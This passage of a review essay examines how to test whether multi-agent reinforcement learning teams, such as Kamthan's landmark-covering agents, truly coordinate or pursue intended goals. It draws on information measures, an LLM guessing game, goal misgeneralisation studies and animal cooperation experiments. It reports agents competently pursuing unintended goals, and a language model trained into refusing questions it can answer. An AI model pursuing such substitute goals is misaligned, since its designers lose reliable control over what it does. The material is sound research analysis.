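| Overcooked (a cooking game), version 1 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Overcooked, version 2 | 0 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 11 of 11 |
| All | 16 of 37 | 26 of 37 | 24 of 37 | 30 of 37 |

Memory improved returns in only 43% of the 37 scenarios, although the history-use measure exceeded its shuffled value in all of them. Tessera and colleagues conclude that success on these benchmarks rarely requires the reasoning that the mathematical model describes. In one MABrax task, the median return was 1,028 points lower with memory. A network can always learn to ignore its memory, so this drop must reflect difficulty in training. The 43% may therefore understate how often memory could help.

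They also write that coordination "frequently relies on brittle, synchronous action coupling rather than robust temporal influence". Their counts give this claim little support. Agents showed both influence over time and same-moment coupling in 20 scenarios, only influence over time in 10, and only coupling in 4. The audit also didn't replace any agent's partners, which would have tested brittleness directly. Better evidence for brittleness comes from the prediction game that Tessera and colleagues designed in 2025, where scores roughly halved when scripted partners joined.

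The particle worlds are the exception to the audit's sceptical conclusion, as the only suite in which every scenario met all four criteria, though the suite has just three tasks. In cooperative navigation, memory raised the median return by 2.50, and MAPPO outperformed IPPO by 0.96. If these returns use PettingZoo's default reward scale and 25-step episodes, 2.50 is a gain of 0.1 per step. An agent would gain that much if the team's distance sum were 0.2 lower, or if it had one fewer collision with a teammate every five steps. Memory might help because agents don't observe their teammates' velocities but can infer them from successive positions. It might also just help an agent stick with the landmark it has chosen.

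Tessera and colleagues looked more closely at three tasks, using agents trained by MAPPO with memory. Cooperative navigation had the highest history use and private information flow of the three, and its influence over time was about 0.12. Influence was higher, above 0.15, in a task where a stationary speaker has to direct a listener through a narrow message channel. In the third task, where each agent observes its partner's goal and can send richer messages, history use was only about 0.06. They infer that agents in cooperative navigation "condition on each other's private trajectories to avoid overlapping landmarks".

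### What the measures can detect in agents without memory

Kamthan's agents have no memory, so three of the four information measures must be zero for them. The audit therefore gives him less support than it appears to, even though his task is one of the few it covers that seem to call for real coordination.

A memoryless network's action probabilities depend only on its current observation. Given that observation, the agent's past can't improve our prediction of its action, so history use is zero. If two agents draw their actions separately, those actions are also independent given both observations, so same-moment coupling is zero. This is true even of a yielding team whose agents respond to each other at every step, for the same reason that the reaction team has a zero in the last column of the lamp table.

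As defined, private information flow should be zero for every team whose agents act separately and share no source of randomness. Even an agent with memory can act only on its own past and current observation, so if we know both completely, nothing in a teammate's private record can improve our prediction of its action. A positive estimate for such a team must come from the approximations, such as a window that leaves out earlier steps, or from estimation error. The estimates may still be useful as a rough indicator, since Tessera and colleagues detected private information flow in 20% of layouts in the first version of Overcooked and 82% in the second, whose designers deliberately hid information from some players. But they don't show that agents in cooperative navigation use information private to their teammates, which those agents have no means of obtaining.

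Tessera and colleagues warn that their estimators are biased in small samples and that the measures shouldn't be used as strict pass-or-fail tests. The published values suggest that the error is substantial. In the Overcooked layout "cramped room", IPPO agents scored 0.16 for history use without memory and 0.08 with it, but the score without memory should be exactly zero. The error probably arises because conditioning on an observation requires many moments with the same observation, and long observations rarely repeat. The estimator therefore has to group similar observations. Within a group, the previous observation may still help to identify the current one, so the past appears to affect the action.

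Shuffling the actions doesn't correct for this, because it also destroys the link between observation and action that causes the error. A better comparison would keep every recorded observation and draw each action again from the agent's own network. The new actions would depend on the observations exactly as before, so if they gave the same score, the score would be an artefact.

Influence over time is the only measure that can be very informative about Kamthan's agents, because it does not condition on the current observation. If agent one moves unexpectedly and agent two reacts on the next step, agent one's past helps to predict agent two's action. A fixed-index team should score about zero, since each agent's own past already determines where it is and which way it will steer. Collisions can raise that score, because an agent has to steer back after a teammate pushes it off course.

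A yielding team should score above zero, but perhaps not by much. An agent's own past includes its teammates' previous positions, so only the unpredictable part of a teammate's latest move can raise the score. If teammates' moves were perfectly predictable, the score would be zero even for an agent that constantly adjusted to them.

The 0.12 that Tessera and colleagues report is therefore weak evidence that agents trained on this task respond to one another in some way. The figure comes from agents with memory that trained for 10 million steps by default. Kamthan's agents trained for at most 1,500 episodes, or 37,500 steps at the default episode length, which is about 270 times fewer. His landmarks may also have stayed in the same places, unlike those in the standard task. The audit makes it more plausible that agents can learn to respond to teammates in cooperative navigation, but it doesn't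 show that Kamthan's agents did.

The audit includes one result for memoryless agents on the example task. Tessera and colleagues added random noise, up to half of each input's normal variation, to the observations of IPPO agents. Returns fell further in cooperative navigation than in the task with rich messages, so these agents rely on their observations. But the noise affected all the inputs together, and a fixed-index agent would also do worse with noisy observations of its own landmark.

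### Groups of language models

Information measures can also be applied to teams of language models, whose developers often claim that the whole is greater than the sum of its parts. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tested this claim with a guessing game. Ten copies of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 each proposed a whole number, and the numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents couldn't communicate, didn't know how many others were playing, and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. Identical strategies fail here. If the total is 20 too low and all ten agents add 5, it ends up 30 too high, and the group may swing back and forth indefinitely.

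Riedl ran 200 groups under each of three prompts. The *plain* prompt gave only the rules, the *persona* prompt also gave each agent a character with an occupation and personality, and the third added an instruction to think about what the other agents might do. He looked for synergy, which is information that several sources provide together but not separately. If two people each toss a coin, neither coin alone tells us anything about whether the two match, but together they settle it. One of his measures is

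S = I(V_t ; V_(t+1)) − Σ_k I(X_(k,t) ; V_(t+1))

where V is the group's total error and X_k is agent k's guess, adjusted for the target. S is positive if the group's error predicts its own next value better than the individual guesses do when we add up their separate contributions. A second measure looks for synergy between pairs of agents. A third asks how well the guesses of three agents jointly predict the group's next error.

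| Result | Plain | Persona | Persona and "think about others" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence that S is above zero, after bias correction | p = 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | p = 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ | p = 0.02 |
| Evidence that three agents jointly predict the group's error | p = 0.974 | p = 0.846 | p = 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

Riedl found the strongest evidence for synergy under the plain prompt, where three agents' guesses did not reliably predict where the group was heading. Synergy alone is therefore a poor indicator of useful coordination. The groups became predictable in this sense only when agents were instructed to think about others, and even then adding a third agent's guesses to those of the best pair barely improved the prediction. Agents also differed from one another more consistently when they had personas, and more consistently still when they also received the instruction.

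However, the groups' success rates did not differ significantly across the three prompts. Riedl found that neither synergy nor redundancy (information that agents provide in duplicate) predicted success alone, but that the combination did (p = 0.014). He also estimated that the third prompt improved performance indirectly by increasing synergy, but this effect was borderline (p = 0.053). *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) uses the study to illustrate that coordination requires a balance between integration and differentiation. This claim goes further than the data, because Riedl randomly assigned the prompts but not the levels of synergy or redundancy, which he acknowledges develop alongside performance. The prompts can therefore explain differences in the groups' behaviour, but the study doesn't establish that balancing synergy and redundancy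 causes success.

The results for individual groups are also odd, because only about 3.5% had a p-value below 0.05 on the first measure, when chance alone should produce about 5%. Pooling all the groups nevertheless gave a p-value below 10⁻¹⁶. This can happen if many groups have moderately low p-values, but it makes the conclusion depend heavily on whether the shuffled data are a fair comparison. Riedl repeated the analysis with other estimators and with time trends removed, and three other large models gave similar results. A smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, mostly kept swinging between too high and too low.

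The feedback in this game resembles the lamp, because all ten agents receive it and adjust to it. But it also depends on their guesses, and it is the only way one agent can affect another. Riedl's main comparisons shuffle the agents' identities or shift their guesses in time. Shifting each agent's guesses separately breaks their connection to the shared feedback as well as to one another, so a result that disappears under this test could have come from either connection.

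Riedl cautions that synergy doesn't imply sophisticated cognition, and notes that it also arises among simple reinforcement learners and in models of contagion. The second member of the reaction team needs only one rule, "go the opposite way to whatever moved first", and doesn't have to represent the first agent's aims or plans. If we replaced the first agent with a ball that rolled left or right at random, the rule would work just as well, and the mutual information would still be one bit.

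## Tests that change the goal

An agent that pursues a target should still follow it when a researcher separates the target from everything that accompanied it in training. In cooperative navigation, a landmark always occupies the same slot in the agents' lists, and if Kamthan kept his landmarks in the same places, its location is also fixed. During training, an agent that steers by the slot or the location can reach the landmark as reliably as one that steers by something more general. Their behaviour differs only when a researcher separates the landmark from these cues.

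Researchers call the resulting failure goal misgeneralisation. In a new situation, an agent competently pursues a goal other than the one its designers meant to teach. This can happen even when the reward function contains no mistakes, if the two goals earned about the same reward in training.

### Coins, cheese and keys

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave what they describe as the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation. They used arcade-style games in which a program generates new levels, so agents couldn't succeed by memorising sequences of moves. They trained networks without memory using PPO, the method Kamthan used. In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level, gets past enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for touching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end.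 When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agents generally ignored it and continued to the end of the level, still dodging enemies competently.

Three other tasks separated different pairs of goals.

| Task | Training | Test | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with cheese | Cheese always in the top right corner | Cheese in a random place | Went to the top right corner |
| Maze with a coloured shape | Reward for reaching a yellow line | A red line and a yellow gem | Chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials |
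| Keys and chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chest |

In the third task, only opening a chest earned a reward, and half the keys in the test were useless. Some agents even spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the icons in the corner of the screen that showed the keys they were carrying. The yellow gem is a less clear case because nothing in training indicated whether colour or shape mattered. Choosing the gem is a mistake only if the designer meant "line".

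An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it sometimes. Langosco and colleagues therefore worked out how often their agents would have touched an invisible coin. The agents touched the real coin more often than that, so it still had some effect on them. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment with another training method and a network with memory. Their agents earned almost the same reward whether the coin was visible or not, which suggests that they ignored it. Both sets of agents ran to the right, so plots of their paths would have looked much the same.

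In the original result, the agents might also have been heading for the wall at the end of the level rather than just going right. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable, and the agents went through it all 114 times they reached it. The critic, however, gave its highest estimates of future reward when the agent was next to the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to those estimates. Training had fitted the actor and critic networks to different substitutes for the coin. Examining Kamthan's critics to learn what his agents pursue could therefore give the wrong answer.

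### Following a partner into penalties

Another of Shah and colleagues' examples bears more directly on claims about coordination because it involves a partner. The agent moves through a simulated 3D world with obstacles and coloured spheres. It must visit the spheres in an order that changes from episode to episode, and it receives a reward for each correct visit and a penalty for each wrong one. In training, a scripted partner often visited the spheres in the correct order and then disappeared at a random moment. The agent learned to follow the partner and remember the route. It received no reward for following, although an additional training objective required its network to predict the partner's relative position.

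Shah and colleagues then introduced an "anti-expert", a partner that always goes to a wrong sphere next. They tested each type of partner with 100 random seeds in worlds with five spheres. The agent kept following the anti-expert and did far worse than a policy that moves at random. The agent's inputs included its latest reward, so it received evidence of the error at every wrong sphere.

The agent comes from *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), which describes further tests of how closely it copies its partner. In one, two opposite routes were both correct, and the partner demonstrated one of them. Across 1,000 trials, every route the agent completed went in the demonstrated direction. When the partner began correctly but went wrong halfway, the agent followed it into the wrong spheres. When the partner demonstrated a wrong route and then vanished,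 the agent continued along that route alone.

The same tests suggest that a lack of skill contributed to the failure, because the agent couldn't solve the task without a partner. It may never have learned to search for the right order by itself. But lack of skill doesn't explain why it kept walking into penalties, which it could have avoided without searching. According to Shah and colleagues, an agent that did nothing would usually have scored 0 or 1.

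This agent responded to its partner about as closely as an agent can, and doing so ruined its score. Evidence that Kamthan's agents respond to their teammates would therefore not show that they pursue full coverage, which needs a separate test.

### How much variety training needs

Shah and colleagues caution that they designed many of their examples to produce goal misgeneralisation, so the examples don't indicate how common it is. Both early studies found that a little variety in training could prevent it. Langosco and colleagues greatly improved their CoinRun agents by placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels. Shah and colleagues varied the coin's position within the last 20% of the level, and their agents then went to coins anywhere in the level.

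Later work shows that such small amounts are not always enough. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) built three grid tasks and varied α, the share of training levels in which the intended goal and an easier substitute call for different behaviour. When the cheese was usually in a corner, agents with ordinary training kept heading for the corner until α reached about 10%. The threshold was also about 10% in the task with keys and chests, but only about 1% when the substitute was a dish that usually held the cheese.

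A threshold can exist because training may stop before a policy is optimal. Suppose each level's return lies between 0 and 1. A policy that does perfectly where the two goals agree and fails completely where they differ then loses at most α on average. If training stops once the policy is within ε of the best possible average, it may settle on this policy when α is no larger than ε. Kamthan's results don't rule this out, since a team could fail on every layout of a certain kind and still reach 91% if those layouts made up 9% of episodes.

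Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested a remedy, training on the levels with the highest regret. Regret is the gap between the best achievable return and the agent's own. An agent that pursues the corner has high regret whenever the cheese is elsewhere, so these levels come up more often. When given the exact best achievable return, their most flexible version prevented the failure at every positive α they tried, down to 0.001%. When the program had to estimate that return, the same version did worse on keys and chests than ordinary training did.

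If a policy doesn't follow the intended goal, its behaviour in new situations might still be orderly. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze. Most of the agents then trained on a second object. The researchers tested every agent on all 276 pairs that can be made from 24 objects, with 100 mazes per pair. They gave each object a score for each agent and modelled its choices as

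P(agent chooses A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B)))

Scores fitted to three quarters of the data correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Training did not require this consistency, because the reward never depended on a choice between two unfamiliar objects.

Agents were also still attracted to features of the first goal after they had trained on the second. A team trained on fixed landmarks and later switched to random ones might therefore still be somewhat drawn to the old locations.

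Brown and Young found that shape usually influenced their agents more than colour did, whereas Langosco and colleagues' agents preferred the yellow gem to the red line. The earlier result may therefore depend on those particular objects or on how the networks were built. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) re-examined the choice in small mazes without dead ends and notes that even an agent moving at random usually reaches one of the objects before time runs out. Reaching an object is therefore poor evidence that an agent is pursuing it, and a preference is informative only if the agent also gets there much faster or more often than a random agent would.

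### Making the goal worthless

Animal psychologists have a test that changes the target's value but not its location. In outcome devaluation, which Adams and Dickinson used in 1981, a rat learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then makes the food unpleasant while the rat is away from the lever, for example by pairing it with illness. When the rat returns to the lever, the experimenter withholds the food, because otherwise the rat could learn from pressing that the lever now leads to something unpleasant. If the rat presses less from the start, it must have combined what it knew about the lever with what it later learned about the food. If it presses as much as before, the pressing looks like a habit.

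Van Seijen and colleagues (2020) and Wan and colleagues (2022) developed a counterpart for machine learning. A learner first learns an environment in which two places give rewards. The researcher then changes the reward at one of them, lets the learner experience only the area nearby, and afterwards starts it from far away. A learner with a model of where its moves lead can work out that its usual route is no longer the best one, whereas a learner that has only stored a good action for each situation has to relearn the route step by step.

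Neither test can be run on Kamthan's agents with their weights frozen, because they receive no reward once training ends. The design therefore rules out the strongest sense of a goal, in which behaviour follows the current value of an outcome. The agents could still, in principle, have a fixed internal objective, but it couldn't be updated. Adding a reward input would not have guaranteed success, as the agent that followed the anti-expert shows.

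A researcher could run a version of the test by resuming training. Dropping landmark two from the reward formula would not be enough, because the agent standing on it would have no reason to leave while its teammates covered the other two. The new formula would have to penalise standing there, just as illness makes food unpleasant rather than neutral. The researcher could then retrain the team only on episodes that start near landmark two and test it on distant starts. But Kamthan's training method learns no model of where moves lead, so retraining can change behaviour at distant starts only because the same weights also control it there. The test would therefore mostly measure how the network generalises.

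### A procedure for the landmark task

Changing the target's location or label is more practical. The researcher freezes the weights and runs the team from the same starting positions with and without each change. For every episode, the researcher should record where each agent finished and which landmark it was on. Kamthan's coordination score, the number of landmarks covered divided by the total, would distinguish a team that misses one landmark from one that misses all three.

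*Redraw the landmarks.* If the landmarks moved between training episodes, this changes nothing and serves as a check. If they never moved, it separates landmarks from places, and the outcome needn't be all or nothing. With fixed landmarks, an agent's own position determines the direction to its landmark, so the network can steer by either or by a mixture. Suppose it gives weight a to the old location L_old and 1 − a to the landmark's current location L_new. From position p, it steers along

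a·(L_old − p) + (1 − a)·(L_new − p)

An agent that gives weight a to the old goal location and 1 − a to the new one would stop at p = a·L_old + (1 − a)·L_new. With a = ½, it would stop halfway between them, where there is nothing. Comparing each agent's final position with both locations gives an estimate of its a, which is more informative than a success rate.

One test is to *shuffle the landmark order* separately for each agent. The predictions for the five candidate policies apply to this test, and the log should record whether an agent that goes to the wrong landmark has gone to the one in its usual slot.

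*Moving one landmark mid-episode*, after the agents have settled, and giving them another 25 steps tests whether the agent on that landmark follows it. The test can't show whether a network without memory revises a plan, because such a network can't compare the landmark's new position with its old one. The episodes in which no landmark moves should also run for 50 steps, since longer episodes can alter behaviour by themselves. In one of Shah and colleagues' tasks, agents trained on 25-step episodes learned to collect shields against monsters. In 200-step episodes, they kept collecting more shields than they needed after most of the monsters had gone, and so collected fewer of the apples that earned reward.

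A variation is to swap two landmarks. The landmarks look identical, so the layout stays the same and only their slots change. Agents that have learned only to keep the landmarks covered should stay where they are. Fixed-index agents on the swapped landmarks will cross the map to trade places. The final success rate might hardly change, so the researcher should count how many agents leave a landmark they had already covered.

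*Adding a decoy* requires a new team, because the input to Kamthan's agents has room for only three landmarks. The new agents would observe four objects, each with a number that marks it as a landmark or a decoy. In training, the decoy could always be on the left and the landmarks on the right. Swapping the sides would then show whether the agents identify landmarks by the number or by the side. Decoys can attract agents for other reasons too, as Arghal and colleagues found with useless keys in a language model's grid task.

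### How many episodes and training runs

Before running these tests, the researcher has to decide how large a fall in success would matter. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that Langosco and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralisation requires low reward without specifying what counts as low. Suppose a fall from 91% to 81% would matter. The number of episodes needed in each condition is about

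n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size. Here

n = 7.85 × (0.0819 + 0.1539) / 0.01 ≈ 185

The number of episodes needed depends on the size of the fall. Detecting a fall to 86% would take about 635 episodes per condition. Ten per condition would be enough to detect a fall to 22%, which shuffling should cause in a fixed-index team. Even 370 episodes in total is only a quarter of Kamthan's longest training run.

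These numbers apply to one trained team. Episodes from the same run all use the same three networks, so they are not independent evidence about the training method. If a run happened to produce fixed roles, 10,000 episodes would confirm those roles very precisely but would not show how often training produces them, because each run is only one observation of what training produces.

If a share q of all runs steer by slot, the probability that five out of five do is q⁵, which is below 5% when q is under 0.55. So if all five of Kamthan's runs steered by slot, he could claim with 95% confidence that at least 55% of runs do. To claim at least 90%, he would need 29 out of 29. At 1,500 episodes each, those 29 runs would take about 1.1 million training steps in total, roughly a ninth of what Tessera and colleagues used by default for a single run.

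### Lack of skill or lack of the goal

A defender of Kamthan's claim could object that agents that fail after a change may have had the goal but been unable to cope with the new situation. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) calls this capability misgeneralisation and explains why it matters to distinguish it from having the wrong goal. For agents that plan with a model of the world, improving the model should help when the problem is incompetence, but it makes an agent with the wrong goal better at pursuing that goal.

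The objection is sometimes right. When Shah and colleagues turned the sphere-visiting agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent, so its failure isn't evidence about its goal.

One way to tell whether an agent is pursuing a different goal or is incompetent is to check whether it reliably reaches something else. Langosco and colleagues did this formally in a small grid, using Orseau and colleagues' distinction between an "agent", which has a goal, and a "device", which follows a direct rule. A policy that went to the goal's old location had a 0.9999 probability of being an agent. A policy that had memorised one route, and got stuck when it started elsewhere, had a probability of 0.07. These results depend on the list of possible goals, which included every accessible square. Without the old location on the list, the first policy might have looked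 incompetent too.

A test can also keep the task equally difficult. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, gave a small language model multiple-choice questions labelled A or B. They first trained it to imitate two characters. "Alice" answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, and "Bob" did the opposite. They then used reinforcement learning on questions labelled A only. Accuracy on those rose from 40% to 63%, while accuracy on questions labelled B fell from 40% to zero. The questions were identical apart from the label, so the model hadn't lost the ability to answer them. However, the researchers deliberately trained both behaviours into the model, so the result doesn't show how often such failures occur naturally. Refusing to answer is also hardly the competent pursuit of another goal.

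Shuffling the landmark list has the same advantage. The starting positions, the landmarks and the distances the agents must travel do not change. If an agent goes straight to the landmark listed in its usual slot while another landmark stays empty, it can steer but has chosen the wrong landmark.

A test that moves landmarks that were fixed in training is harder to interpret, because an agent that goes accurately to an old location may never have learned to use its landmark inputs. Shah and colleagues provisionally define a system as capable of a task if it can learn the task much faster than a new system could. Kamthan could continue training the team on random layouts and compare its progress with an untrained team's. Fast learning would suggest that the team already had most of the skill. But the extra training might also create the goal that he was trying to show was absent. In a network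 this small, using the landmark inputs and heading for the landmarks may depend on the same few connections. If so, the agent could not have had the skill without the goal.

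## Tests that change the partner

An agent that follows its landmark wherever a researcher moves it may still ignore its teammates. To test this, the researcher can keep the layout the same and change only what one teammate does. If the agent's choice of landmark depends on its teammates, some of these changes should alter that choice. If the agent goes to the same landmark whatever the teammate does, the team probably succeeds because training fixed the agents' roles in advance.

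Such tests bear mainly on coordination in sense (b), actions that respond to teammates, and less on prediction.

### A predator that stops hunting

An early experiment found that agents responded to one another much less than their success as a team suggested. Barton, Waytowich and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring collaborative emergent behavior in multiagent reinforcement learning*, trained three predators to catch a prey in one of the particle worlds. The prey could accelerate 33% harder than any predator and had a 25% higher top speed, so a lone predator would rarely catch it. Whenever one predator touched the prey, all three received the same reward. They trained for 100,000 episodes with MADDPG, which gives every agent's critic information about all the agents' states and actions.

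For comparison, the researchers scripted two other teams. *Chasers* accelerate straight towards the prey at the maximum rate and ignore one another. *Spring predators* also head for the prey, but simulated springs connect them, so each one's movement depends on the others at every moment.

| Predators | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Influence of one predator on the others |
|---|---|---|---|
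| Chasers | 1.85 | 0.66 | indistinguishable from zero |
| Spring predators | 4.29 | 0.92 | strong |
| Learned predators | 13.70 | 2.57 | at most slightly above the chasers' |

Barton and colleagues label these rewards "log scaled", which is hard to reconcile with their remark that the learned predators earned roughly ten times as much as the others. On a natural-log scale, the gap of 11.85 between learned predators and chasers would mean a ratio of about 140,000. Dividing the reported rewards directly gives a ratio of 7.4, so they are probably unscaled.

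They measured influence with convergent cross mapping (CCM), a method from ecology. If predator A influences predator B, then B's path contains traces of A's. For example, if B swerves whenever A comes close, someone with a record of B's path could partly reconstruct where A was. CCM does this in three steps:

1. Describe each moment by B's position then and at a few earlier moments.
2. Find other moments when B's recent path was nearly the same.
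3. Average A's positions at those other moments, and use the result as an estimate of A's position now.

The score measures how well the estimates match A's real positions. It should rise as the researcher uses more of the record, because a longer record contains closer matches. This rise is the "convergence" in the name. Reconstructing A from B successfully is evidence that A influences B, not that B influences A.

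Two predators chasing the same prey will have related paths even if they ignore each other. Barton and colleagues dealt with this by making one predator stop hunting during the test and move like a double pendulum (one pendulum hanging from the end of another), which can swing very irregularly. Since that predator's path no longer depended on the prey, any relation between its path and the other predators' paths should come from its influence on them. Grupen's later estimate of influence among pursuers didn't include such a step.

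The pendulum predator could still have affected its teammates indirectly, by making the prey flee. The chasers are a useful control because they also follow the prey and showed no detectable influence. The control is imperfect because the prey also learned, and prey trained against chasers may flee differently from prey trained against learned predators.

Barton and colleagues conclude that good performance doesn't guarantee coordinated behaviour. In their results, the spring predators influenced one another strongly but earned less than a third of the learned predators' reward, so strong influence doesn't guarantee good performance either. In a follow-up, *Coordination-driven learning in multi-agent problem spaces*, Barton, Waytowich and Asher (2018) proposed using CCM as a training signal so that agents would learn to coordinate deliberately. They expected that maximising influence would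 probably make agents oscillate together and ignore the task.

The case that the learned predators didn't coordinate is weaker. It rests on one measure and ten test episodes per strategy, and the researchers mention no repeated training runs, so the result may come from a single learned team. The test episodes lasted 2,000 steps, 80 times as long as those in training. The springs' influence is also easier for CCM to detect because they act all the time. Learned predators might respond to one another only at certain moments, such as when one of them is about to reach the prey, and a brief response would be hard to detect in a long record.

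The pendulum partner also makes the low score hard to interpret. A predator that has learned to cut off prey that its partner drives towards it has nothing to cut off when the partner swings about aimlessly, so ignoring the partner may be its best option. The low score therefore shows that the learned predators took little notice of a useless partner, but it doesn't show that they would have ignored a useful one.

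Barton and colleagues define collaboration as the amount of causal influence between agents. A team whose members each guard a fixed area would therefore score zero, as it would on mutual information, however well it divided up the work. The blocking predator in Tsutsui and colleagues' hunt came close to guarding a fixed area.

Researchers with a simulator can run the same episode twice, with the same starting positions and random numbers, and change only one agent's path. Until the other agents' surroundings change in some other way, any difference in their actions is a response to that agent. The researchers therefore don't need statistical reconstruction methods like CCM, which ecologists need because they can't rerun an ecosystem with one animal behaving differently.

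### Animals that have to pull together

Psychologists have long tested animal cooperation by varying what the partner does. In one standard test, the loose-string task, a platform with food on it lies out of reach of two animals, and a single string runs from one animal, around the platform, to the other. The platform slides towards them if they both pull at once, but if only one pulls, the string comes loose and the food stays put.

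Seed, Clayton and Emery (2008), in *Cooperative problem solving in rooks (Corvus frugilegus)*, gave this task to eight rooks, which solved it quickly and without training. But when a partner was late getting into the test room, the rook already there pulled without waiting. When offered a choice between a platform that one bird could operate alone and one that required two, four of six rooks showed no preference.

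A rook that pulls any string it sees would behave like this. When the experimenter lets both birds in together, that rule leads them to pull at the same time and cooperate, although neither times its pull to match the other's. Similarly, agents with fixed roles can cover three landmarks without adjusting to one another.

Plotnik, Lair and colleagues (2011) found that elephants did wait for a partner. In *Elephants know when they need a helping trunk in a cooperative task*, they tested six pairs with a sliding table and a rope. After the elephants had learned to pull together, the researchers released one of each pair 5 seconds before its partner. Once a pair had succeeded three times in a row, they lengthened the delay by 5 seconds, up to 25. All six lead elephants completed this training within 30 trials and made 3 to 12 errors each.

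The researchers then gave each lead elephant 60 trials with delays of 1 to 45 seconds. The elephants waited successfully in 88% to 97% of them. With delays longer than any in training, they succeeded 70% of the time on the first day and 98% on the second.

An elephant could do this by learning to pull when another elephant arrives, without learning why that helps. Plotnik and colleagues therefore ran a control in which the partner arrived but its end of the rope lay coiled out of reach. Four of the five elephants in this analysis pulled significantly more often when the partner had a rope than when it didn't. One never pulled in the control trials, and another pulled only once.

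Plotnik and colleagues discuss a simpler explanation even for this. A partner that takes hold of the rope makes it tense, so an elephant might hold its own end and pull when it feels the tension. With the partner's end out of reach, the rope never tenses. They reply that an elephant waiting for tension should have stayed until its handler called it back, but four elephants sometimes walked away before their idle partner did or soon after. They accept, though, that an elephant might leave just because its partner has left.

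They also take the variety of the elephants' methods as a sign that the animals understood more than a single learned cue, but one of these methods suggests the opposite. A young elephant put her foot on her end of the rope to keep it from slipping away and let her partner do all the pulling. This method works whether or not she pays attention to her partner's arrival, and she succeeded in 97% of trials, as often as the best of the elephants that waited.

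Keas, a species of New Zealand parrot, waited even longer but failed the control with the missing rope. In *Keas Perform Similarly to Chimpanzees and Elephants when Solving Collaborative Tasks*, Heaney, Gray and Taylor (2017) trained four birds to wait, and the birds then succeeded in 75% to 92% of trials with delays of up to 65 seconds. When the keas had to choose between an apparatus with a rope for the partner and one without, they chose correctly in 14, 9, 9 and 10 of 20 trials, where guessing would give about 10. Heaney and colleagues point out that the task may have been confusing in other ways. Taken at face value, though, the results show that an animal can wait reliably for a partner without attending to whether the partner can do its part.

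Researchers have often treated waiting as the key sign of understanding, reasoning that an animal that understands its need for a partner should wait for one that is late (*Pet dogs prefer to work alone*). But waiting depends heavily on training. According to *Recent developments in parrot cognition*, two studies of keas with similar methods found success rates of 18.9% and over 83%. In the study with the low rate, the birds had learned the task with a human who always held the other end and pulled with them, so they had never needed to attend to a partner's timing. In *Partner Choice in Raven (Corvus corax) Cooperation*, ravens that had failed to wait in earlier experiments began to wait with practice, and 7 of 11 eventually succeeded at least once after waiting.

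This makes it risky to infer from a failure that a species can't take account of partners, or that a training method can't produce agents that do. Agents whose teammates always did their part during training had no more reason to learn to watch them than those keas did. Success after training on delays isn't conclusive either, since the animal may have learned only a cue. Plotnik and colleagues write that the line between learning and understanding is hard to draw.

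*Cooperation in bottlenose dolphins* draws more useful distinctions. An animal might notice that a partner is present, notice what the partner does, adjust its own actions to the partner's in time or space, or make that adjustment because it understands the partner's role. The delay and missing-rope tests can provide evidence for the first three but much less for the last, since a cue such as tension in the rope can produce the same adjustment.

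### Partners from other training runs

Researchers can also replace a partner with an equally skilled one that learned separately. Cross-play does this by pairing agents from different training runs. Researchers call it zero-shot coordination when agents cooperate well at their first meeting, without further training.

Cross-play is a good way to detect conventions. Suppose each of Kamthan's five runs settled on fixed slots in the landmark list, and that chance decided which agent got which slot. Choosing a network from any run for each of the team's three positions gives 5³ = 125 possible teams. Five are the original teams, which would almost always succeed. Another 60 have two agents from one run and a third from another. The first two have different slots, and the third agent has the remaining slot with probability 1/3. The last 60 have agents from three different runs, whose slots all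 differ with probability 6/27, or 22%.

If each agent has learned to go to a fixed landmark, then agents paired with partners they did not train with would be as competent as before and would go straight to their usual landmarks, but they would have no agreement about who goes where. Agents from a yielding team should do about as well with new partners as with their own, because they work out the division from everyone's current position. Kamthan could run this test with the 15 networks he already has.

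A team of strangers can also fail because a new partner moves in ways that an agent never encountered in training, and the unfamiliar observations may confuse the agent. The final positions help to distinguish this from a clash of conventions. A clash is probable if two agents sit accurately on one landmark while another stays empty, whereas unfamiliarity is more likely if the agents wander about. In Tessera and colleagues' prediction game, scripted partners reduced the performance of blind agents about as much as that of the other agents. The blind agents received no observations, so unfamiliar ones can't have confused them.

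Success with unfamiliar partners is harder to interpret. Separate training runs may settle on the same convention by chance, and their agents will then coordinate without responding to one another. Agents may also have learned many reactions, such as "if a teammate is closer to this landmark, take the next one" and "if a teammate is in the way, go round". An agent with enough of these reactions can handle every partner in a test without predicting what any of them will do. To find the limits of these reactions, researchers need partners whose positions are a misleading guide to where they are going, such as one that always heads for the furthest landmark. An agent that copes with such a partner may still be relying on another learned reaction rather than a prediction.

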